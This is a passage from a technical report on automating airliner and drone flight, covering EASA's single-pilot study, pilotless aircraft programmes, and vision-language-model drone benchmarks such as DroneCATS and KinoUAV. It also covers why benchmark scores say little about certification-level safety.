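A single-pilot airliner would therefore need much of the same equipment as a pilotless one, but the equipment could be less reliable. Suppose the automatic system fails to complete one flight in 1,000 safely. If it takes over only when the pilot collapses, which happens once in a million hours, the accident rate from this cause is 10⁻⁹ per hour. If it flies every flight with no pilot on board, and each lasts two hours, the rate is 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, or 500,000 times higher. The comparison assumes a healthy pilot would catch the system's failures in normal use, which is optimistic.

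### EASA's conclusion and its earlier timetable

Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that extended minimum-crew operations are as safe as flying with two pilots in the cockpit. They named incapacitation detection, cross-checking and sleep inertia as the main problems. For single-pilot operations, they found several significant issues still unresolved.

This does not prove that smaller crews are more dangerous, but the people who want the change bear the burden of proof. The study found important jobs for which they had described no adequate replacement. Cross-checking may be the hardest to replace. Software can check whether a pilot has shut down the correct engine, but it cannot judge in every situation whether a diversion is sensible.

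EASA accepted the result but limited it to current cockpit designs. It redirected its rulemaking towards advanced technology for flights with two pilots. AINonline's *EASA Pauses Its Single-pilot Operations Research* (2025) describes this change as a pause. EASA thinks a "Smart Cockpit", which reduces workload and monitors the crew's alertness, might eventually make new kinds of operation possible, but it would first need a proven safety benefit in normal two-pilot service.

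As with the digital co-pilot, developers could gather data under human supervision. They could compare an alertness monitor's alarms with what the second pilot noticed, although they would see very few pilots suddenly collapse.

EASA had once expected much faster progress. Its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 1.0* (2020) describes autonomous flight as the most discussed use of machine learning in aviation. According to Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*, EASA foresaw in the roadmap the potential for single-pilot operation of large airliners by 2030 and fully autonomous operation by 2035. These dates drew on what industry had told the agency, and they were forecasts of what technology might allow, not commitments to approve such operations.

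The dates then slipped. AviTrader's *Single-pilot commercial flights on hold until at least 2030* (2023) reports that EASA had ruled out single-pilot flights before 2030 but was considering letting one pilot fly alone for parts of a flight by 2027. The agency's second roadmap moved the date for fully autonomous airliners to around 2050. Since the study, EASA has required evidence that does not yet exist before it will allow even solo cruise.

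### What manufacturers, unions and ICAO want

Airbus and Dassault asked EASA to allow single-pilot operation during cruise. According to AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase*, they cited pilot shortages and better rest on long flights. The proposal was meant for modern aircraft such as the A350 and would have required solo pilots to meet higher standards of health and experience. AFM.aero's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) expected Airbus to continue its research despite EASA's pause.

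The savings depend on the rules for working hours. Long flights now carry extra pilots so that everyone can rest, and the manufacturers hope to need fewer of them. But Rutten and colleagues, assuming that regulators would leave the limits on duty time unchanged, found extra costs for equipment and training and no expected financial benefit. If regulators extended the limits, a flight might legally reach its destination only if one pilot completed the planned rest. Pilots in the A350 trial feared that this would make them reluctant to wake a colleague.

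Pilots' unions oppose smaller crews. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, argued in a working paper for the 42nd Assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) that automation can add safety for two pilots but cannot compensate for the loss of one. The European Cockpit Association welcomed the study's conclusion and, FLYER reports, believes progress towards single-pilot airliners has stalled for now.

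The unions have jobs to protect, but the study supports their argument about present-day cockpits. IFALPA also doubts that anyone could ever manage the new risks, a broader claim that the study did not try to establish. AFM.aero attributes EASA's pause partly to union opposition, whereas EASA cites the research.

According to AVweb, one-pilot cruise would also need approval from ICAO, the United Nations agency that sets international aviation standards. IFALPA's paper is a submission to ICAO and does not express ICAO's position. ICAO does not appear to have endorsed flying large airliners with fewer than two pilots in the cockpit.

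### Does human error cause 80% of accidents?

Supporters of automation often point out that human error contributes to 70% to 80% of accidents. If so, removing the humans might seem to prevent most accidents.

Holbrook and colleagues at NASA questioned this reasoning in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019). Jets worldwide made about 244 million departures from 2007 to 2016 and had 388 accidents. If human error contributed to 80% of these accidents, it contributed to about 310. But PARC/CAST, a joint working group of US regulators and industry, reported in 2013 that pilots deal with an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of normal flights, which would be 48.8 million flights over the same ten years. Pilots therefore handled about 157,000 flights with a malfunction for every accident linked to human error.

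This ratio does not mean that pilots prevented 48.8 million accidents. Many malfunctions are minor, and an automatic system could handle some of them just as well. A machine would not have avoided all 310 accidents either, because "human error" can include mistakes by mechanics and controllers, and a pilotless aircraft would still depend on mechanics, programmers and remote staff.

To find the risk of removing pilots, someone would have to estimate how the replacement would perform on the same flights:

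change in accidents = malfunctions the system handles fatally but pilots would not + new errors by the system − pilot errors the system avoids.

Even if the system avoided all 310 accidents and made no new errors of its own, it would make flying more dangerous if it fatally mishandled more than 310 of the 48.8 million malfunctions, or one in 157,000. Neither count shows whether it could keep to that rate. Accident reports describe pilots' failures in detail, but little is recorded about most of their successes beyond an entry in a maintenance log.

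The 80% figure is an even weaker argument for removing just one pilot. Most of those flights had two pilots, who caught many of each other's mistakes before they could cause an accident. A pilot flying alone would have nobody to catch their mistakes, so human error could cause more accidents.

### Three pilotless programmes

Several companies have skipped the single-pilot stage. Their aircraft carry a few passengers or some cargo, so they do not have to meet the rules for large airliners. EASA has so far published only draft guidance for Level 3, which may include these aircraft.

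The Chinese company EHang has come furthest in pilotless passenger flight. Its EH216-S is a small electric aircraft that takes off vertically and carries two passengers, who have no flight controls. China's aviation regulator gave it a type certificate in October 2023, and in March 2025 issued the first certificates that let operators carry paying passengers. The early services were mainly short sightseeing flights. China's approval of the aircraft does not oblige the FAA or EASA to approve pilotless passenger aircraft.

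Reliable Robotics is automating the Cessna Caravan, a single-engine aeroplane that often carries cargo. The FAA accepted the company's certification plan in 2023. That November, a Caravan flew with nobody on board while a remote pilot supervised it from a control centre about 50 miles away. Wisk, which Boeing owns, is developing an electric air taxi for four passengers and began flight-testing the full-size version around the end of 2025. At that time, neither company had FAA certification for its system.

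| | EHang EH216-S | Reliable Robotics Caravan | Wisk air taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | Type certificate in China, 2023 | FAA accepted the plan in 2023; not certified by the end of 2025 | Applying to the FAA; not certified by the end of 2025 |
| Remote staff | A command centre monitors flights | A remote pilot supervises and handles the radio | Supervisors each oversee several aircraft and can step in |
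| If the link is lost | The aircraft must finish its set route or land by itself | The aircraft must continue and land automatically | The aircraft must follow a plan set in advance |
| Safety-critical functions | Flies fixed routes; use of trained models unclear | Conventional, rule-based automation | Rules that give predictable results, according to Wisk |

#### When the radio link fails

All three designs have to cope with losing contact with the ground because nobody on board can take over. In the United States, a drone that loses its control link can broadcast transponder code 7400 to alert controllers. They can keep other traffic away if they know what the aircraft will do next, so it should follow a plan they already have.

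Suppose the link to the remote pilot fails once in 1,000 flight hours. To keep the resulting accidents below 10⁻⁹ per hour, the aircraft must finish the flight safely in all but one in a million of these cases. The remote pilot therefore cannot be the only protection against any failure that might happen while the link is down. Such a failure can also have the same cause as the loss of the link. For example, an electrical fault could disable the radio and damage the navigation system, and the remote pilot would then be unable to help.

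Even with a working link, the operator may be slow to respond. They first have to notice the problem, work out which aircraft has it and, like a pilot who has just woken up, understand what that aircraft is doing.

#### How many aircraft one person can supervise

Pilotless flight saves more on staff if each supervisor looks after more aircraft. If each aircraft needs close attention for 2% of its flight time, and their problems are independent, a supervisor with three aircraft will have two or more needing attention at the same time about 0.1% of the time. With 20 aircraft, this rises to about 6%.

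Problems on aircraft that share a supervisor will often have a common cause. A thunderstorm, a closed airport or a navigation outage can affect every aircraft in a city within minutes, so a supervisor who copes easily on a normal day might face several emergencies at once.

#### Pilotless does not have to mean trained

Reliable Robotics and Wisk have chosen predictable, rule-based software for the functions that keep the aircraft safe. This lets their engineers write requirements and trace them to code in the usual way. The companies still have to show that the rules cover enough situations and that the sensors detect other traffic reliably.

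They can do this partly because they keep the task simple. A cargo aircraft flying between known airports, or an air taxi flying between prepared landing sites, encounters fewer surprises than an airliner that may have to divert at any point during an ocean crossing. Remote staff can also handle the conversations and unusual decisions for which a developer might otherwise want a language model.

A certificate for either aircraft would therefore be good evidence that a regulator can approve flight without a pilot on board, but little evidence about whether a trained model could do the flying. EHang's certificate has the same limit unless the EH216-S turns out to rely on a trained model for a safety-critical function.

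## What drone navigation and object-following benchmarks measure

Some researchers who work with small drones let a general-purpose AI model make every flying decision, unlike Reliable Robotics and Wisk. They use vision-language models, which take images and text and return text. They compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test flights with scoring rules. The main result is usually the success rate, which is the share of test flights (called "episodes") that meet the benchmark's own definition of success.

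The drone team at the South Korean company NAVER released DroneCATS, one of the broadest of these benchmarks, in September 2026. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes running ten models on the benchmark in simulation and using five of them to fly a real drone.

### How a vision-language model steers a drone

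Suppose that a user types "go to the white car". The drone's forward camera takes a picture, and the software shrinks it to 640 by 360 pixels. The model receives this picture, the instruction, its own last five actions and a fixed text that explains the rules. It replies with one of four actions:

- **Go:** fly towards a point in the picture. The model gives the point and a distance in metres.
- **Rotate:** turn on the spot by up to 90 degrees, usually to look for the target.
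- **Think:** hover, then fill in a short written plan before choosing the next action.
- **Finished:** hover and declare that the drone has arrived.

A conventional controller carries out the action, the camera takes another picture, and the loop repeats.

For a "go" action, the controller has to turn a point in a flat picture into a direction in space. The model gives the point's horizontal position u on a scale from 0 at the left edge to 1,000 at the right, and the distance ahead, d. The simulated camera sees 90 degrees from side to side, so the point lies to the right of the drone by

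s = (u/500 − 1) × d.

If the model outputs u = 750 and d = 10 metres, the point is five metres to the right and ten metres ahead. The controller turns the drone about 27 degrees and flies towards the point for at most 2.5 seconds, at up to 1.2 metres per second. Each action outdoors therefore covers at most three metres before the model needs a new image.

The controller shortens the step when the model estimates a distance of less than five metres, and brakes at less than two. It does not measure the distance itself, so if the model estimates that a nearby wall is 20 metres away, nothing else in the loop corrects the mistake.

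Park and colleagues left out any planner or checker so that they could compare models rather than whole systems. Other systems they cite are closer to the monitored designs used in run-time assurance. OnFly verifies the model's proposals before the drone acts on them. In Fly0, the model answers about once every two seconds while a separate planner works out the flight path 50 times a second.

### The simulated flights

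DroneCATS has four tasks. In "approach", the target is in view at the start and stays still. In "search", the drone starts facing away from the target. In "track", the target is in view but moves, and in "search and track", the drone must first find a moving target. Each task has 20 episodes, set in a residential neighbourhood and on a campus. Each model flew all 80 episodes twice, with up to 300 seconds per attempt. The drone typically started about 16 metres from the target.

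An episode succeeds if the model declares arrival while the drone is within five metres of the target's centre and the target is in the camera's view. Inside houses, the limit is 2.5 metres. Flying close to the target without declaring arrival counts as a failure. The table also shows how often each model entered this arrival zone, whether or not it declared arrival.

| Model | Approach | Search | Track | Search and track | Overall success | Entered the zone | Seconds per answer |
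|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 87.5% | 67.5% | 55% | 47.5% | 64.4% | 72.5% | 3.5 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 62.5% | 47.5% | 70% | 50% | 57.5% | 65% | 2.0 |
| GPT-5 | 55% | 37.5% | 62.5% | 65% | 55% | 71.2% | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.5% | 47.5% | 40% | 40% | 46.2% | 51.2% | 2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60% | 45% | 25% | 27.5% | 39.4% | 40.6% | 1.0 |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B, fine-tuned | 35% | 35% | 27.5% | 27.5% | 31.2% | 32.5% | 0.6 |
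| Qwen3.5-9B | 32.5% | 15% | 32.5% | 5% | 21.2% | 63.1% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 12.5% | 5% | 7.5% | 0% | 6.2% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13.8% | 0.8 |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 26.2% | 0.6 |

The first four are closed models from large AI companies. The others are smaller models that anyone can download, except the fine-tuned one, which NAVER trained further on flying tasks. The number in a model's name, such as 27B, is its size in billions of weights.

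Results for the same model and task differed between the two rounds of flights by five percentage points on average, and by as much as 20. The gap between Gemini 3.7 Flash and the small models is therefore reliable, but the order of models with similar scores, such as Gemini Robotics-ER 2 and GPT-5, could easily change in another round.

The list omits GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, which their developers released or announced in September 2026. GPT-5 dates from 2025. Newer models may well recognise targets better and follow the arrival rule more reliably, but they would gain less on moving targets if they also took several seconds to answer.

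### Slow answers

GPT-5 entered the arrival zone almost as often as Gemini 3.7 Flash. It did better than Gemini on moving targets but worse on stationary ones. Park and colleagues attribute the difference on moving targets to latency, the time a model takes to answer.

A rough calculation shows how latency matters. If the drone hovers while it waits for each answer, then

average speed = distance per action / (latency + flying time).

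With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the drone averages 3 / (3.5 + 2.5) = 0.5 metres per second. With GPT-5, it averages about 0.77. The outdoor targets move at 0.3 metres per second, less than a quarter of walking pace, so the drone can catch one with either model by flying straight at it. But if every other action is a small turn, its average speed falls to about 0.5 metres per second with GPT-5 and about 0.3 with Gemini, which is too slow to gain on the target.

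A smaller test in another simulator, Isaac Sim, supports this explanation. The simulator ran so slowly that only about 0.4 seconds of simulated time passed while a model took four seconds to answer. Claude Opus 5 rose from 46% overall to 71%, while the fine-tuned model lost the benefit of its speed and fell to 18%. However, the test had only 28 episodes on one street, and the images looked different, so latency may not account for the whole change.

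The "think" action also takes time. When Park and colleagues removed it, success on moving targets rose from 29.1% to 37.8% across the ten models. They also changed the instructions for a model that gets stuck, which may explain part of the gain.

Fast answers are not enough by themselves. Qwen3.5-27B answers in one second and still succeeded on only about a quarter of the moving targets.

### Arrivals that the model never declares

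Qwen3.5-9B entered the arrival zone in 63.1% of its flights but succeeded in only 21.2%. In one episode it was inside the zone by its seventh action but never declared arrival in 83 actions. The 2B version of Qwen and the original Cosmos model often flew past the target and ended up farther from it than they had started.

Park and colleagues think these models have trouble following standing instructions. Across the nine models they did not train themselves, the share of visits to the zone that ended in success had a correlation of 0.95 with the models' ranking on SysBench, a test of obeying instructions over a long conversation. However, nine models is a small sample, and SysBench is in Chinese.

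The instructions may be part of the problem, because they tell the model to declare arrival only when the target fills a large part of the picture. A skateboard 80 centimetres long and five metres away takes up about 8% of the picture's width, so a model that followed this rule literally would not declare arrival at that distance, even though the benchmark's rules would have allowed it.

Further training largely removed the problem for one small model. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Cosmos3-Edge-2B, which had never declared arrival, on about 51,000 examples made from public images with known distances, mixed with general training data. None of the images came from the benchmark. The model's success rate rose from 0% to 31.2%, and it succeeded in nearly every flight in which it entered the zone.

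### What the score ignores

A wrong declaration does not fail an episode. The drone hovers, and the model can try again until time runs out. Qwen3.5-27B made an average of 39.4 declarations per episode, and about 39 of them were wrong, since the first correct one ends the episode. If each declaration released a parcel, the drone would drop dozens in the wrong place during a single delivery.

This makes some of the results look better than they are. Qwen3.5-27B succeeded on 97% of its visits to the zone, but that doesn't show it can detect arrival. A model that declared arrival after every movement would also succeed on nearly every visit, as long as it kept the target in view. The fine-tuned model made about 12 declarations per episode, so it often declared arrival when it had not arrived. GPT-5 made only 1.5 per episode, but missed more of its real arrivals.

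The score does not account for collisions. Success depends on the declaration, the distance and whether the target is visible. Park and colleagues sort failures into six kinds, such as never finding the target or circling until time runs out, none of which is a collision. Under the published rule, a drone that scraped a wall on its way to the car could still succeed. The Isaac Sim test ran with collision checking, but its results do not include a collision rate.

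### The same models on a real drone

For the real flights, Park and colleagues used a DJI Tello, a small drone with a Wi-Fi link, in two rooms. Each of five models flew each task five times, for a total of 100 flights. The targets included an umbrella, an egg, a toy plane and a person. The model had to declare arrival within 1.5 metres of the target, and an observer judged each declaration.

| Model | Approach | Search | Track | Search and track | Overall | Overall in simulation |
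|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B, fine-tuned | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 55% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 45% | 64.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 21.2% |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in nine of its ten flights to stationary targets and in none of its ten flights to moving ones. Park and colleagues attribute the failures with moving targets to the video and command links, which add a delay to every action. They do not give the size of the delay, but by the earlier formula, a small one could be enough to cause these failures. The Tello covered at most 1.5 metres per action, in 2.5 seconds, and its targets moved at 0.15 metres per second. If a target started eight metres away and moved straight ahead, Gemini would need about 65 seconds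 to come within 1.5 metres of it without extra delay. With two extra seconds per action, it would need about 173 seconds, longer than the 150-second limit on each flight. The fine-tuned model would need only about 45 seconds with the same delay.

The fine-tuned model's speed helped it achieve the best overall result, but only narrowly, with 11 successes in 20 flights to Gemini's nine. It did worse than Gemini on stationary targets, where there was plenty of time.

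Park and colleagues suggest using DroneCATS as a proxy before real flights, because results in simulation and real flight were correlated (0.57 across the 20 combinations of model and task). It may help in choosing which models to try, but it would have been a poor guide to Gemini's performance on the "track" task, where the model scored 55% in simulation and 0% in the air.

### One model in charge of four drones

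DroneCATS also tests how well a model manages four drones at once, a task a little like supervising several pilotless aircraft from the ground. In one arrangement, the model receives all four pictures and chooses all four actions. In the other, it sends written orders to four separate copies of Gemini Robotics-ER 2, each of which flies one drone.

All nine models without extra flight training did better as commanders than when flying the drones directly. Gemini 3.7 Flash rose from 50% to 93.3%. When the large models flew the drones directly, each round of actions took about seven seconds. Smaller models often gave every drone the same order. Qwen3.5-27B sent all four drones towards the same point in their pictures in 75% of its "go" actions, even though each drone's picture was different.

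Only part of the gain came from the commander, since the models flying the drones were already good pilots. Without a commander, they succeeded every time on the easiest task, finding a car by its number plate. On the hardest task, the drones had to find three numbers, add them and fly to the matching sign. They managed this in only 10% of episodes without a commander, compared with 80% under Gemini 3.7 Flash. The fine-tuned model achieved just 3.3% as commander, because its extra training had taught it to fly but not to give orders.

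### KinoUAV counts the collisions

*KinoUAV* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a collision rate as well as a success rate. In the simulated task, the drone first follows a rough direction and distance to the target area, then looks for an object that matches a written description. It succeeds if it finishes within six metres of the object.

In their system, a vision-language model chooses the next waypoint, up to ten metres away, and a smaller network estimates how much free space lies ahead and below, then selects an acceleration. In 1,000 test flights in familiar scenes, the best version succeeded in 89.3% of flights and collided in 6.0%. On a map not used in training, it succeeded in 64.6% and collided in 8.9%.

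A system's success rate does not reliably indicate its collision rate. Of two earlier systems, AerialVLA succeeded far more often than TravelUAV (52.3% against 20.1%) but also collided more often (28.3% against 16.9%). KinoUAV's software normally rounds the network's output to the nearest of 13 permitted accelerations. When the researchers removed the rounding, success fell by only 1.4 points, to 87.9%, while collisions rose from 6.0% to 9.8%.

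KinoUAV also pays more attention to flight dynamics. DroneCATS asks for a point to fly to, whereas KinoUAV limits how quickly the drone can change speed and includes drag. For a drone flying in a straight line at speed v, the acceleration is

a = u − 0.2v − 0.01v²,

where u is the acceleration that the controller commands, at most one metre per second squared. Drag cancels this at about 4.1 metres per second, which is therefore the top speed. The model is still simple. It leaves out wind and assumes that another controller deals with gravity. The obstacles stand still and all the flights are simulated. The researchers plan to add disturbances and moving obstacles, and to study how to transfer the trained models to real drones.

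### UAV-Flow++ learns from real pilots

*UAV-Flow++* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers short manoeuvres such as passing a tree on the left, circling a car or landing beside a person. Its main contribution is real flight data. Certified pilots, each with more than 800 hours of experience, made 30,692 short flights over three university campuses while watching only the drone's own video.

The team trained a model called FlowVLA on a selection of these real flights and on simulated ones. It succeeded in 75.6% of 273 simulated test episodes, compared with 73.1% when trained without the real flights, so the real flights helped only modestly in simulation. Reinforcement learning in the simulator then raised the success rate from 75.6% to 93.2%. This extra training covered four kinds of manoeuvre, and success on the others fell slightly towards the end.

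FlowVLA handles delay better than the DroneCATS loop. It predicts ten positions at once, covering the next two seconds, so the drone can keep moving while it waits for the next set. The software measures the delay and skips positions that are already out of date. With a delay of 0.6 seconds, it skips the first three. The model still runs on a ground computer, so the drone depends on a radio link.

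A collision ends an episode, but the headline results do not show how many failures were collisions. The test episodes take place on the same simulated campus as the simulated training flights. The researchers also flew real drones indoors and outdoors, and they show pictures of successful manoeuvres but give no success rate. The indoor examples use FlowVLA, while the outdoor ones use another team's model adapted to the task.

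### UAV-Track VLA keeps the target in view

In DroneCATS, a "track" episode ends as soon as the drone catches the target. *UAV-Track VLA* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether a drone can keep following a target. The simulated drone follows vehicles and pedestrians through towns in CARLA, a simulator made for self-driving cars. It succeeds if it lasts 200 steps without losing the target, or leaving the allowed distance range, for 15 frames in a row.

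The model answers in 0.057 seconds, about 60 times faster than Gemini 3.7 Flash did in DroneCATS, but it often lost its target. At the longest permitted range, it followed pedestrians successfully in 61.8% of episodes and vehicles in 37.9%. When it was told to stay close to a vehicle, its success rate fell to 12.7%. In towns it had not seen in training, it kept up with distant pedestrians in 55% of episodes.

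Zhang and colleagues measure only success and how long the drone keeps track of the target, and neither measure counts collisions. They also keep the simulated drone level, although a real multirotor drone tilts to speed up, slow down or turn, and its camera usually has to compensate. They leave flights on a physical drone to future work.

| Benchmark | What counts as success | Collisions | Flight dynamics | Real flights by the model |
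|---|---|---|---|---|
| DroneCATS | Declaring arrival near a visible target | Not scored | Short steps at up to 1.2 m/s | 100 scored flights with one drone, 18 with two |
| KinoUAV | Finishing within 6 m of the target | Reported as a separate rate | Limited acceleration and drag, no wind | None |
| UAV-Flow++ | Completing the manoeuvre and ending in the right place | End the episode | Commands for position and heading | Examples without a success rate |
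| UAV-Track VLA | Keeping the target in view and in range | Not scored | Pitch and roll held fixed | None |

### Why a racing drone could beat human champions

These results contrast with those from drone racing, where an autonomous drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. Racing drones can fly at 25 metres per second, about 20 times the top speed in DroneCATS.

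The Delft drone had a much narrower job. It had to fly through a known series of gates as fast as possible, so it needed to recognise only one kind of object and never interpreted instructions. Its software located the gates in the camera picture and combined their locations with motion-sensor measurements to work out where the drone was. A small neural network then sent commands directly to the motors.

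Speed was the main advantage of this design. At 25 metres per second, a drone travels 88 metres in the 3.5 seconds that Gemini 3.7 Flash takes to answer, and 15 metres in the 0.6 seconds that the fine-tuned model takes. A small network on board can issue hundreds of commands a second, so the drone moves only a few centimetres between commands. The developers could also train the network by reinforcement learning, because a race has a clear score and a simulator can repeat the same course as often as needed.

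The Delft drone could not have followed the instruction "go to the black chair", which a general model can attempt without any training in flight. It also did not have to be safe in the way an aircraft does. A team whose drone crashes in a race loses a result, so developers can accept a risk of crashing to get a faster lap.

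## What a benchmark score can show about aviation safety

A benchmark score shows how often a model finished a task, but a regulator needs to know how often the model would cause harm in service. A developer who offers the score as evidence of that rate has several problems to address, the most basic being that the benchmark includes too few flights.

### How little a few flights can show

In the real flights of DroneCATS, Gemini 3.7 Flash reached a visible, stationary target five times out of five, for a score of 100%. If the true chance of success is p and the flights are independent, the chance of five successes is p⁵. A 95% confidence interval excludes any p that would make such a good result less than 2.5% likely:

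p⁵ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.48.

The interval runs from about 48% to 100%, so a model that fails half the time could plausibly have gotten the same score. The table shows the same calculation for longer perfect records.

| Flights, all successful | Lowest plausible success rate | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 1 in 2 |
| 20 | 83% | 1 in 6 |
| 100 | 96.4% | 1 in 28 |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 1 in 270 |

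Repeating a flight gives less evidence than flying a new episode. Park and colleagues flew each of their 80 simulated episodes twice, making 160 flights per model. The second flight has the same start, target and scene, so it mainly shows how much the model's behaviour varies from run to run. If both flights of every episode ended the same way, the 160 flights would give no more information than 80, and the margin of error around Gemini's 64.4% would grow from about 7.4 to 10.5 percentage points. The search episodes also reuse the other episodes' starting positions, with the drone turned round. All 80 episodes take place on just two maps, so for a claim about a town the model has never seen, the effective sample size is closer to two than to 160.

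Certification targets are rates per flight hour, and the tests are too short to show that a model meets them. Each model's 20 real flights lasted at most 50 minutes in total. Even if nothing dangerous had happened, the 3/n bound would show only that dangerous events occur less than 3.6 times per hour. Meeting the target for major failure conditions would require 300,000 hours without such an event, or 7.2 million flights of the maximum length, 2.5 minutes.

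### Finishing the task and avoiding harm

More flights would narrow the interval around the success rate, but the rate still wouldn't show how often aircraft collide, violate airspace or lose control. Of the benchmarks described earlier, KinoUAV comes closest to measuring harm, because it reports the share of flights with a collision.

A rough conversion turns that share into an hourly rate. The routes in the dataset average 146 metres, and the best system flew at an average of 1.68 metres per second, so a typical flight would last about 87 seconds. With collisions in 6.0% of flights,

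0.060 / (87/3,600) ≈ 2.5 collisions per flight hour.

On the map that the system had not seen in training, the figure is about 3.7. The actual flights may have been somewhat longer or shorter than the average route, but this would hardly affect the comparison with a target of 10⁻⁵. If the system had completed all 1,000 test flights without a collision, it would have flown for about 24 hours, enough to show a rate below one collision in eight hours.

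A higher success rate can also come with more collisions. Yang and colleagues compared two versions of their system, neither of which received the distance to the target. One had the target's direction and description for the whole flight. The other first flew to the right area and only then looked for the object. The second version collided in 12.5% of flights, compared with 17.9% for the first, but its success rate was also lower, at 76.8% compared with 79.5%. The difference in success could be due to chance, but the difference in collisions is too large for that.

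A low collision rate can mislead too. Without extra training for the task, the 2B version of the model Qwen3-VL collided in 23.0% of flights and the 4B version in 43.3%. But the 2B version came within 20 metres of the target in only 1.0% of its flights, compared with 42.3% for the 4B version, so the 2B version may have avoided some obstacles by never getting near them.

Smooth flying is not a reliable measure of safety either. KinoUAV measures how quickly the drone turns. The version that turned most slowly was trained on 1% of the data and collided in 68.5% of flights, possibly because it turned too little to avoid obstacles.

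A flight can also count as a success despite a dangerous manoeuvre. Like the DroneCATS rule, KinoUAV's success formula has no term for collisions and checks only where the drone finishes. A drone that crossed a closed airfield or passed a metre from a pedestrian would score the same as one that took a careful route. The collision rate would not distinguish them either, because neither drone hit anything. The collision rate also counts brushing a branch and hitting a child's head equally, whereas certification depends on how severe the outcome is.

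### From the simulator to a real drone

Park and colleagues base their case for DroneCATS as a proxy on the correlation of 0.57 between simulated and real success. To calculate this rank correlation, they ranked the 20 combinations of model and task by simulated success rate and again by real success rate, then compared the two orders. A value of 1 would mean identical orders, and 0 would mean no relation.

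The result is unlikely to be pure chance, but much of it comes from a single model. The original Cosmos3-Edge-2B accounts for four of the 20 combinations and never succeeded in any of them, in simulation or in the air. Without it, the published success rates give a correlation of about 0.35, which could easily be chance with 16 combinations. Among these 16, the correlation is about 0.73 for stationary targets and −0.36 for moving ones. Neither figure is precise, with only eight combinations in each group, but there is no sign that success in the simulator predicted which models would catch a moving target.

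The benchmark therefore seems useful for ruling out very poor models before anyone risks a drone, but it is less useful for choosing among the rest. On the "track" task, the fine-tuned Cosmos model scored only 27.5% in simulation but performed best in real flight, so a developer who flew only models that scored above 30% would have rejected it.

Results can change even between two simulators. The rankings of the ten models in AirSim, the main simulator, and in Isaac Sim had a high correlation of 0.85. But Qwen3.5-27B dropped from 39% in AirSim to 14% in Isaac Sim, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B rose from 6% to 36%. In Isaac Sim, Qwen3.5-27B declared arrival in 27 of 28 episodes, but it was too far away in 23 of those 27.

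A score on one task may not predict performance on another either. Park and colleagues took the agent design from MissionBench, a benchmark with stationary targets that are at least partly visible from the start, and tested it on one DroneCATS map. On the easiest task, the MissionBench design and their own each succeeded in nine of ten flights. On the two tasks with moving targets, the MissionBench design succeeded in none of 20 flights, while theirs succeeded in six.

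### From a drone to an airliner

Speed is the most obvious difference between the benchmarks and aviation. Gemini 3.7 Flash typically takes 3.5 seconds to answer. In that time, an outdoor target in DroneCATS moves about one metre, which is well within the five-metre arrival zone. An airliner on approach at 70 metres per second covers 245 metres in the same time and, on a normal glide path, descends about 13 metres.

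A conventional autopilot could keep flying the airliner during the 3.5-second delay, but decisions would have to wait. If a vehicle drives onto the runway when the aircraft is 60 metres up, about 16 seconds remain before touchdown, and waiting for one answer takes about a fifth of that time. Unlike the drone in DroneCATS, an aeroplane cannot hover until the answer comes, and climbing away also takes time and height.

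The published response time is also a median, so half of the answers took longer. A safety case would need a time limit that answers almost never exceed. Because the large models run on a remote server, that limit would have to hold even when the network is busy.

The tests leave out much of what makes flying difficult. KinoUAV omits wind, and neither it nor DroneCATS appears to include a failed motor, a blocked sensor, conflicting air traffic or a controller's instruction. Their scores do not show how an AI would handle these conditions, and a developer would have to include them in the aircraft's operational design domain or exclude them from it.

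Adding more random flights wouldn't solve this. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 flight hours, the chance of seeing it in the roughly 13 hours one model could fly in the main DroneCATS test is about 0.013%. Testers have to cause such failures deliberately and then weight the results, as with the hazy runway images.

Benchmark researchers may also have good reasons to remove events that a safety assessor would keep. Park and colleagues re-flew one simulated episode after the drone got stuck at its starting point, and measured some runs again because an overloaded computer had slowed them down. This made the comparison between models fairer. In an aircraft, however, an overloaded flight computer is a failure condition, and the developer has to show what happens next.

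### What benchmarks can establish

Benchmarks are much better at revealing failure modes than at ruling them out, because one flight can show that a failure is possible, but it takes thousands of hours to show that it is rare. In the 18 real flights, two drones repeated the task of adding three numbers, with the possible answers marked on chairs. Nine flights failed. In five, the drones did not find and read all the numbers. In three, the model misread a number or added wrongly, and in one, it found the answer but no drone reached the chair. An engineer can use this list directly in a hazard analysis. The arithmetic errors would be particularly worrying in an aircraft, because a simple monitor would not flag a drone flying steadily towards the wrong chair.

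Benchmarks can also set limits on delay. If a decision must come before the aircraft has travelled 50 metres, then at 70 metres per second the system has about 0.7 seconds to respond, including any delay from the camera or radio link. A model with a median response time of 3.5 seconds fails that requirement, however good its answers are.

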